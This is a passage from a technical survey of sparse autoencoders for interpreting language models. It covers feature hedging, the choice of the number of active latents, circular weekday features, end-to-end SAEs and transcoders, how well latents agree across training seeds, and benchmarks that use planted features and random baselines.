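Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but a smaller dictionary has its own problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts, each latent mixes in parts of correlated concepts that have no latent of their own.

The squared error causes this. Suppose an SAE has one latent for both a general concept and a specific one. The specific concept is present in a fifth of the cases where the general one is, and never without it. Each concept has strength 1 when present, their directions are perpendicular, and the latent has a value of 1 whenever the general concept is present.

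- If the latent writes only the general concept's direction, the error is 0 in four cases out of five and 1 in the fifth, for an average of 0.2.
- If it also writes 0.2 of the specific concept's direction, the error is 0.04 in four cases and 0.64 in the fifth, for an average of 0.16.

The mixture is wrong every time, but its average error is lower. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data like this, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the specific concept never occurs without the general one, so adding it to the reading vector doesn't make the latent active more often. When the two concepts rarely occurred together, the latent instead included a negative amount of the one it wasn't supposed to represent.

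In real models nobody knows the correct directions, so they measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued the training, and checked whether the old latents' writing vectors shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. Such a shift suggests that the old latents had been representing part of the new latents' concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

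In one case, a single added latent became active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early latents have to work without the later ones. But those early latents act like a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general latent's reading vector and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the early parts less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with four features, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both errors. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weights improved scores on several benchmarks but worsened one. Chanin and colleagues don't expect a single set of weights to fix every latent.

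### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers usually treat L0, the number of active latents, as a trade-off in which a higher value makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE learns the wrong latents if it is set too low.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of correlated features, with an average squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. So when L0 is too low, minimising the loss leads to a wrong dictionary, and a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would discard the right one.

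Starting the SAE at the correct solution doesn't prevent this. In a smaller test with two features active on average, they started it there with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the latents away. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

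For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between pairs of writing vectors. Latents that mix the same features overlap more. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the correct L0, and in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so most of them may be too sparse.

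But the figure of 200 isn't a general rule. *A is for Absorption* reports the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25–100, depending on the layer, and adds that the best value also varies by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Using the correct L0 isn't enough either. Korznikov and colleagues did so for their artificial data, and most of their SAEs still missed most of the features.

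Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conjecture that mixed latents could explain some of the poor steering results on AxBench. Clamping one would push several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations the model has never encountered, such as a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish at the same time. A latent for French poetry might also contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together, and that negative amount may have no meaning in the model. The conjecture fits AxBench's finding that latents can be good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it. But it can't explain the whole gap between SAEs and the best methods, because steering vectors made from examples also did badly, and they don't depend on L0.

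### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE is designed to find concepts that each have one direction, but some concepts may need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places might split into two independent features, and breeds of dog might split into features that never occur together. The days of the week, arranged on a circle, can't be split either way, because the two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

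An SAE could cover the plane of the circle with a few latents, but most days would then need two of them active at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents that each point to a different part of the circle. No single latent reveals the circle, so Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar writing vectors and plotted what each group reconstructed together. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

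*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same pattern for other curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B, with each latent responding to one small region of the curve or surface. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs can lower their loss slightly by covering such an arrangement with more latents, which may keep them from learning rarer features.

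Even if the model also divides a curve into pieces, its pieces may differ from the SAE's. Apollo Research gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE cuts a curve into 500 segments, while the model uses 100 directions that describe some crucial stretches finely and the rest coarsely. The SAE's divisions are determined by its training loss, which contains no information about which stretches are crucial.

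Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with these circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 out of 49. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that the model needs for this task. GPT-2 also has such circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model can have them without being able to use them for this arithmetic.

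*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) casts doubt on the circle itself. Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers responded little to steps near a weekday and strongly to steps between weekdays, as if the model had seven separate states and no continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

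If the model does have seven separate weekday states, an SAE with one latent for each day would describe them fairly well, and the weekdays would be a weaker argument against SAEs than they first appeared. Weekdays may be a special case, since people also treat days as separate, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. They found that changes in the scores of the weekday names cause much, but not all, of the step-like response.

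### Training on the model's output

Since the loss lacks information about the later layers, an obvious remedy is to include them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with GPT-2 small. An end-to-end SAE replaces the activation with its reconstruction, and the rest of the model, with its weights unchanged, makes a prediction from it. The loss is

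$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's next-token predictions with the original and the reconstructed activation. The KL divergence measures how much the predictions differ, and the second term is the usual L1 penalty with weight $\phi$. The loss no longer includes the error in reconstructing the activation, so the SAE can ignore anything that doesn't affect the predictions.

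A second version's training objective also includes the squared differences between the later layers' activations with and without the SAE. The table compares SAEs at the model's middle layer that worsen its predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE tries to match | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
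| The prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needs at least about twice as many active latents as an end-to-end SAE to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Many of its latents must therefore describe parts of the activation that matter little for those predictions, as Apollo Research suggests. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAE more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end SAE that also matches later activations had label scores at least as good as the standard SAE's.

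Training an SAE to match only the model's predictions left the later layers' activations much further from the originals than a standard SAE did, so the model was apparently computing similar predictions in a different way. Two training runs from different random seeds also produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues fixed most of this by including the later activations in the loss. The errors in the last layers were then about the same as the standard SAE's, and separate runs found similar latents.

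In the $(c, c)$ example, an SAE that has to match only $y = 2x_1$ can still do so with different writing vectors. Suppose it uses one latent whose writing vector has length one, as in Braun and colleagues' SAEs. If the writing vector is (0.71, 0.71), the latent needs a value of $1.41c$ to produce the right output. If it is (1, 0), a value of $c$ is enough, so the L1 penalty favours the direction that the model reads. This is an improvement because steering with the latent no longer changes the entry that the model ignores.

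However, the reading vector is still ambiguous. On the training data, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the latent a value of $c$ and result in the same loss. If training ends with (0.5, 0.5), the latent is active at 0.5 on the new input (0, 1), although $y$ is 0. Removing the latent still pushes $y$ to −1. The SAE would be better for steering but no more reliable as a monitor.

Absorption and the colour and shape problem could also persist under end-to-end training. In both cases the wrong dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the model's predictions don't change. The new loss still includes the sparsity penalty, which would be lower for the wrong dictionary because it uses fewer active latents.

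### Imitating a layer

Transcoders use information about the model in another way, by predicting an MLP stage's output from its input through a set of sparse latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the training loss as the squared error of the predicted output plus a sparsity penalty. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, whose latents contribute to the outputs of all later MLP stages as well. People can steer with a transcoder much as with an SAE, by changing a latent's value and adding the resulting difference to the MLP's output.

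The main advantage is for tracing how one latent affects another. Suppose a researcher has SAE latents before and after an MLP, and an experiment on one text shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a certain later latent. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that this doesn't tell us whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another text, because the MLP's response depends on everything else in its input. If an earlier transcoder latent has value $f_i$ and writing vector $d_i$, its direct contribution to the reading of a later latent with reading vector $e_j$ is

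$$f_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

The value $f_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product in brackets does not, so researchers can calculate which latents are directly connected without running the model on more examples. In the paper's tests, transcoders approximated MLPs faithfully and their latents were interpretable.

A transcoder also leaves out some structure that an SAE would have to represent. In another of Apollo Research's examples, an MLP approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. The neurons' values form a ten-dimensional activation, but the MLP's output depends on only one direction in it, the one that gives $x^2$. Training an SAE on the neurons' values doesn't specifically favor that direction, and the SAE would use latents for the other nine dimensions. A transcoder is trained to predict only the MLP's output, so the other nine dimensions don't affect its loss.

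But a transcoder may not compute $x^2$ in the same way as the MLP. It could use one latent for small values of $x$ and others for larger ones, and predict the output accurately even if the neurons divide up the range differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, with the objection that a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without using the same mechanism. Training a transcoder also gives equal weight to everything the MLP writes, whether or not later layers read it, so it checks only how that one layer uses its input.

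In the $(c, c)$ example, a transcoder that computes $x_1 + x_2$ fits the data as well as the correct one, which computes $2x_1$. Training may well produce the wrong one, because each update changes the reading vector by a multiple of the input $(c, c)$. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and a reading vector that starts near zero ends up near $(1, 1)$. On the new input $(0, 1)$, the transcoder would predict 1 when the layer's output is 0.

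Researchers could discover this by feeding artificial inputs to both the layer and the transcoder and comparing the results. Changing each entry separately is enough when there are only two, but with thousands there are far too many combinations to try, and most would be activations the model never produces. Apollo Research doubts that the basic version of any public method, including transcoders and end-to-end SAEs, handles all of Apollo's examples. It proposes decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations, because the weights determine what each layer does with any input.

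## Whether separate training runs find the same directions

A trained language model's weights are fixed, so the variables it computes with don't change when someone trains another SAE on it. If a dictionary lists those variables, a second run with a new random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, should produce much the same dictionary. A run with different text or more latents should still find many of the same directions. When two runs disagree, at least one has missed some of the model's variables or learned directions that don't match them.

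Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs minimise the same loss. In the $(c, c)$ example, every SAE with one latent learns the direction (0.71, 0.71), even if the next layer uses only the first entry. Absorption also lowers the loss whatever the seed, so separate runs could learn the same distorted latents.

### Matching latents across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed.

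The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the reading vectors and once with the writing vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

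Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The threshold for counting two latents as shared is fairly lenient, since a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and two latents that far apart could steer a model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends also testing whether matched latents have the same effect on the output.

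Some of the latents without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, where guessing gives 0.5. The closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about short groups of characters. Shared latents had better labels on average. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so a latent that someone wants to use for steering might not appear if the autoencoder is trained with a different seed.

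Separate runs shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active per token, and more when training was longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that runs shared over 90% of their latents. The L1 penalty favours one latent over several that add up to the same vector. The TopK loss doesn't, which may explain part of the difference between L1 and TopK SAEs.

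### Which latents recur

With only two runs, we can't tell whether a latent missing from one of them is missing by chance or would be missing from almost every run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs had a latent with a similar writing vector. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table shows the shares of stable and unstable latents for several types of SAE, where "stable" means found in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" means found in at most 5%.

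| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but a worse reconstruction at a similar L0.

Gerasimov and colleagues also left random groups of latents out of the reconstruction. Leaving out stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less than half as often, and their labels tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

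The unstable latents did not recur individually, but the space they spanned together did. This can happen when different sets of latents reconstruct the data equally well, so that which set the SAE learns depends on the random seed. For example, four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any vector in it using non-negative values, and so can the same four rotated by 30 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data, where features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others reappeared in nearly every run. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent, but if the same thing happens in a language model, the plane is real structure in the activations and the individual latents within it are arbitrary.

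In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated labels could still score well. So the stability in the trained model depends on structure that GPT-2 learned in training, not only on how the SAEs were trained. This makes agreement across seeds more informative than a good label about what the model learned.

However, the most important latents aren't always the most stable. In five models with strong massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that the 50 most important latents recurred only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. Each run had divided the dominant direction among a different set of latents. When they removed that direction before training, the top 50 recurred 73–99.5% of the time. In these models, much of the instability of the important latents had a cause that researchers can fix.

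### Why more training doesn't settle it

An SAE's reconstruction can be good while its latents are still changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

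In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, more data reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions, including that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that only one dictionary achieves it. Paulo and Belrose think the first condition fails, because the loss has many local minima where training can stop. The rotated latents in a plane violate the second, which more training would not fix.

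Separately trained SAEs can agree more than those Paulo and Belrose compared. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs with suitable design choices, and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

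Researchers can also estimate from a single SAE which of its latents would recur in other training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this using six statistics from one run, with a score of 0.869, where guessing would score 0.5. It also found that about 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per token, but almost none were when 256 were active.

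### Stitching small and large dictionaries

Dictionary size raises a further problem, because no size is obviously correct. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only divided concepts more finely, researchers could choose whatever level of detail they needed.

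In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some size of SAE gives what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

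Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (3, 4, 0), for a squared error of 4. There are two possible outcomes when we insert a latent from the larger SAE:

- If the latent adds (0, 0, 2), the error falls to 0. The latent is new, because it supplies something the small SAE had missed.
- If the latent adds (3, 4, 0), the reconstruction becomes (6, 8, 0) and the error rises to 29. The small SAE already had this information, so the latent should replace an existing one instead.

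Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by similarity. In GPT-2, latents whose writing vectors had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error when added to it. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's error was noticeably higher wherever that phrase occurred. Small SAEs therefore miss some features entirely, as well as being less detailed.

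Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Combination can explain this, as when latents for "blue" and "square" give way to one for "blue square", but splitting can't. Leask and colleagues investigated this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's writing vectors instead of on activations. They rebuilt each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 writing vectors using, on average, four of 2,304 meta-latents.

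The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the labels of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations, so no size gives a canonical list. They recommend choosing the size that works best for the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

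The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that latents are combinations is less conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing vectors, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Even a perfect split would describe the dictionary, not how GPT-2's later layers treat Einstein. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a latent with a clear label must be a basic unit. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximation among several and to report how stable they are across seeds.

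### The effect of the training text

The text used to train an SAE can matter more than the choice between two related models. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares SAEs trained on web text and on chatbot conversations, using activations from the same small Qwen chat model. The researchers tried to rebuild the model's direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. One latent from the chat SAE did this better than 32 latents from the web SAE.

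The researchers then trained SAEs on the version of Qwen from before its chat training. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's direction better than the chat model's own SAE trained on web text did. Since they trained only one SAE for each condition, differences between seeds could account for some of these gaps.

The absence of a latent for a concept is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Harmful requests are rare on the web, so an SAE trained on web text gains little from using a latent for them, even if the model has a variable for them.

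The training text also affects how well SAEs from different seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the language model had generated, expecting this text to represent the model better. In Pythia 2.8B, SAEs from two seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% when trained on a set of instructions unlike the model's own training text. But in the five models they tested on web text, a standard web collection gave slightly higher agreement than text the model had generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was only about 10% on every dataset, though they used only 150 million tokens for that model, and longer training might have raised agreement.

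### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that we should expect these results even if there is a single correct dictionary. Their theory assumes that a model builds every representation as a sparse sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, which they call atomic features. If the active features vary freely enough in strength, no other dictionary can rebuild the representations exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features.

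In the colour and shape example, a single latent for "blue square" works perfectly only if the strengths of "blue" and "square" stay in proportion. If they vary separately, the latent can rebuild (1, 1) but not (1, 3), and it loses its advantage.

A real SAE has too few latents for all the atomic features, so the theory also has to explain what a small dictionary learns. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

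$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these probabilities for all but the $m$ most common features, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that $C$ is 2 and $T(m)$ is 0.01. The SAE then recovers every feature that is active in at least 2% of texts. If a larger dictionary reduces $T(m)$ to 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A growing dictionary therefore keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

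The proof requires the right number of active latents, a loss close to the best possible, and features that sometimes occur without each other. A separate theorem covers general features that are active whenever a more specific one is. The guarantee is also weak, because the share of the dictionary it covers can shrink as $m$ grows. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theory guarantees. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs on artificial data recovered mainly the most frequent features.

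The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE has latents for both general concepts and their special cases, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

Peng and colleagues tested these with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search for or compare texts.

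About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in all five larger sizes, at the same similarity threshold of 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26–59% of directions matched, though some of the datasets overlapped, which may have raised the upper figure. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave a median match of 1% and never more than 15%, so similar data alone can't explain the agreement.

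To test the third prediction, they used concepts with known hierarchies, such as places, species and the first letters of words. The table shows how often the latent that best detected an initial "a" was active on words with three more specific beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

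At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these cases. Their directions mixed the general "a" with the specific beginning. At the largest size, the general latent again covered nearly all the cases, alongside the specific latents. On this account, many of the combinations that Leask and colleagues found would separate in a better SAE.

The recovery may be due more to the number of active latents than to the size of the SAE. The SAE with 2,048 latents had 32 active per text, while the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs as many active latents as the large ones, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes SAEs mix correlated features.

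### From embedding models to text generators

It is uncertain whether these results carry over to models that generate text, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test of the theory. An embedding summarises a whole text, so its features mostly describe what the text is about. The residual stream also carries intermediate results that later layers need. Massive activations and concepts that share a plane could make the stream harder to divide into separate directions.

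Some results from text generators fit the theory. In GPT-2, the stable latents were active more often than the unstable ones. The fall in agreement as dictionaries grow is also consistent with the theory, because the number of shared latents can rise while the fraction of the dictionary they make up falls. If two small SAEs share 3,000 of their 4,000 latents and two large ones share 20,000 of their 60,000, the fraction falls from 75% to 33%, but the large SAEs agree on many more features.

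The results on sparsity are harder to reconcile. In embedding models, more active latents made the small SAEs' general concepts reappear. In text generators, Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues all found that with more active latents, SAEs trained from different seeds learned less similar features. The numbers of active latents in the text generator experiments may have been wrong for those dictionaries, or the residual stream and MLP outputs may not consist of sparse atomic features to the same degree as embeddings. A test could train SAEs on one text generator with different combinations of dictionary size and number of active latents, using several seeds for each.

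Success in that test could show that a text generator's activations have a natural set of parts, but it would not show whether the model uses them. The results from embedding models can't show this either, because the embeddings are those models' final output and no later layer takes them as input.

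## Tests against known answers and random directions

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. But researchers can make artificial activations from features they chose and check which ones an SAE finds. They can also measure how well an SAE scores when its directions are random or the language model is untrained, which leaves it little to learn from. And for a few narrow tasks, people understand the model's mechanism well enough to build a dictionary by hand.

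### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. The features were active independently of one another, so the data had none of the correlations that cause hedging and absorption. They matched the SAEs' settings, including L0, to the data.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When a few features were very common and most were rare, as concepts are in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9% while explaining about 71% of the variance.

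With this many features in the space, their directions overlap. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 here. If every active feature has strength 1, the other 19 add a random error of about 0.1 × √19 = 0.44 to the reading of any one of them. The near-perfect TopK result shows that an SAE can work despite this error. TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether they limit the number of active latents per token or across a batch, so their opposite results suggest that BatchTopK could have found the right dictionary but its training got stuck. Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding the best sparse dictionary is computationally hard in general.

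*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data meant to be more realistic. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active at once. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal". Features across the whole set are also weakly correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

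Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature that its writing vector matched best. They scored it with F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the right answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

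Matryoshka SAEs got the best F1 despite reconstructing the activations relatively poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best, but their latents matched the planted features badly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became worse detectors. The SAEs had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

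The F1 of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 9% measure different things. F1 is an average over latents, so features without a latent don't lower it, even though 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of 16,384 features. The recovery rate, from Korznikov and colleagues, is the share of all planted features that an SAE found.

The latents' directions were also less accurate than their F1 scores might suggest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same data and paired their writing vectors with the true directions. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs. Even at 0.79, a push of 10 units along the writing vector moves the activation 7.9 units along the true direction and 6.1 units at right angles to it.

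Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on this benchmark too. TopK again did best, with an average similarity between true and learned directions of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on L0. Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31 or 0.38, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of the five types they tried, which did not include TopK. The two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures, so I would not rely much on either ranking or on the exact figure of 9%. Still, no SAE on the benchmark recovered all the true directions.

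Chanin and Garriga-Alonso constructed their data so that the linear representation hypothesis is true of it, and they conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis holds, but it can't show that the hypothesis holds in real models, where SAEs may fail and the hypothesis may also be false. Part of the shortfall comes from having too few latents, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as the problem to solve, since real SAEs also have too few.

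### Random directions

With real activations there are no planted features to count, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained SAE from one that had been prevented from learning properly. They handicapped SAEs in three ways:

- **Fully frozen decoder:** the writing vectors are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the writing vectors start at random and can turn, but never more than 37 degrees from where they started.
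- **Frozen encoder:** the reading vectors are random and never change. Only the decoder learns.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results. Probing measures how well a single latent (or five together) can classify texts by properties such as language or topic. Guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
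|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fully frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. Researchers copy the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris" and check what the model writes. A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still write that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

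Labels fitted the soft-frozen SAE's latents almost as well as the trained SAE's. Given only a latent's label, a language model predicted whether the latent was active with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the trained one. Some of the soft-frozen SAE's latents had quite abstract labels, such as one for words about kindness and other good traits. The SAE with a frozen encoder did much worse. Predictions were more than 70% accurate for only about 30% of its latents.

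The paper's abstract reports that the random baselines match trained SAEs in label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the fully frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline achieved both. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.55 in editing at this L0, and 0.57–0.62 in the paper's comparison across L0 values, where the trained SAE scored around 0.73. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 in probing.

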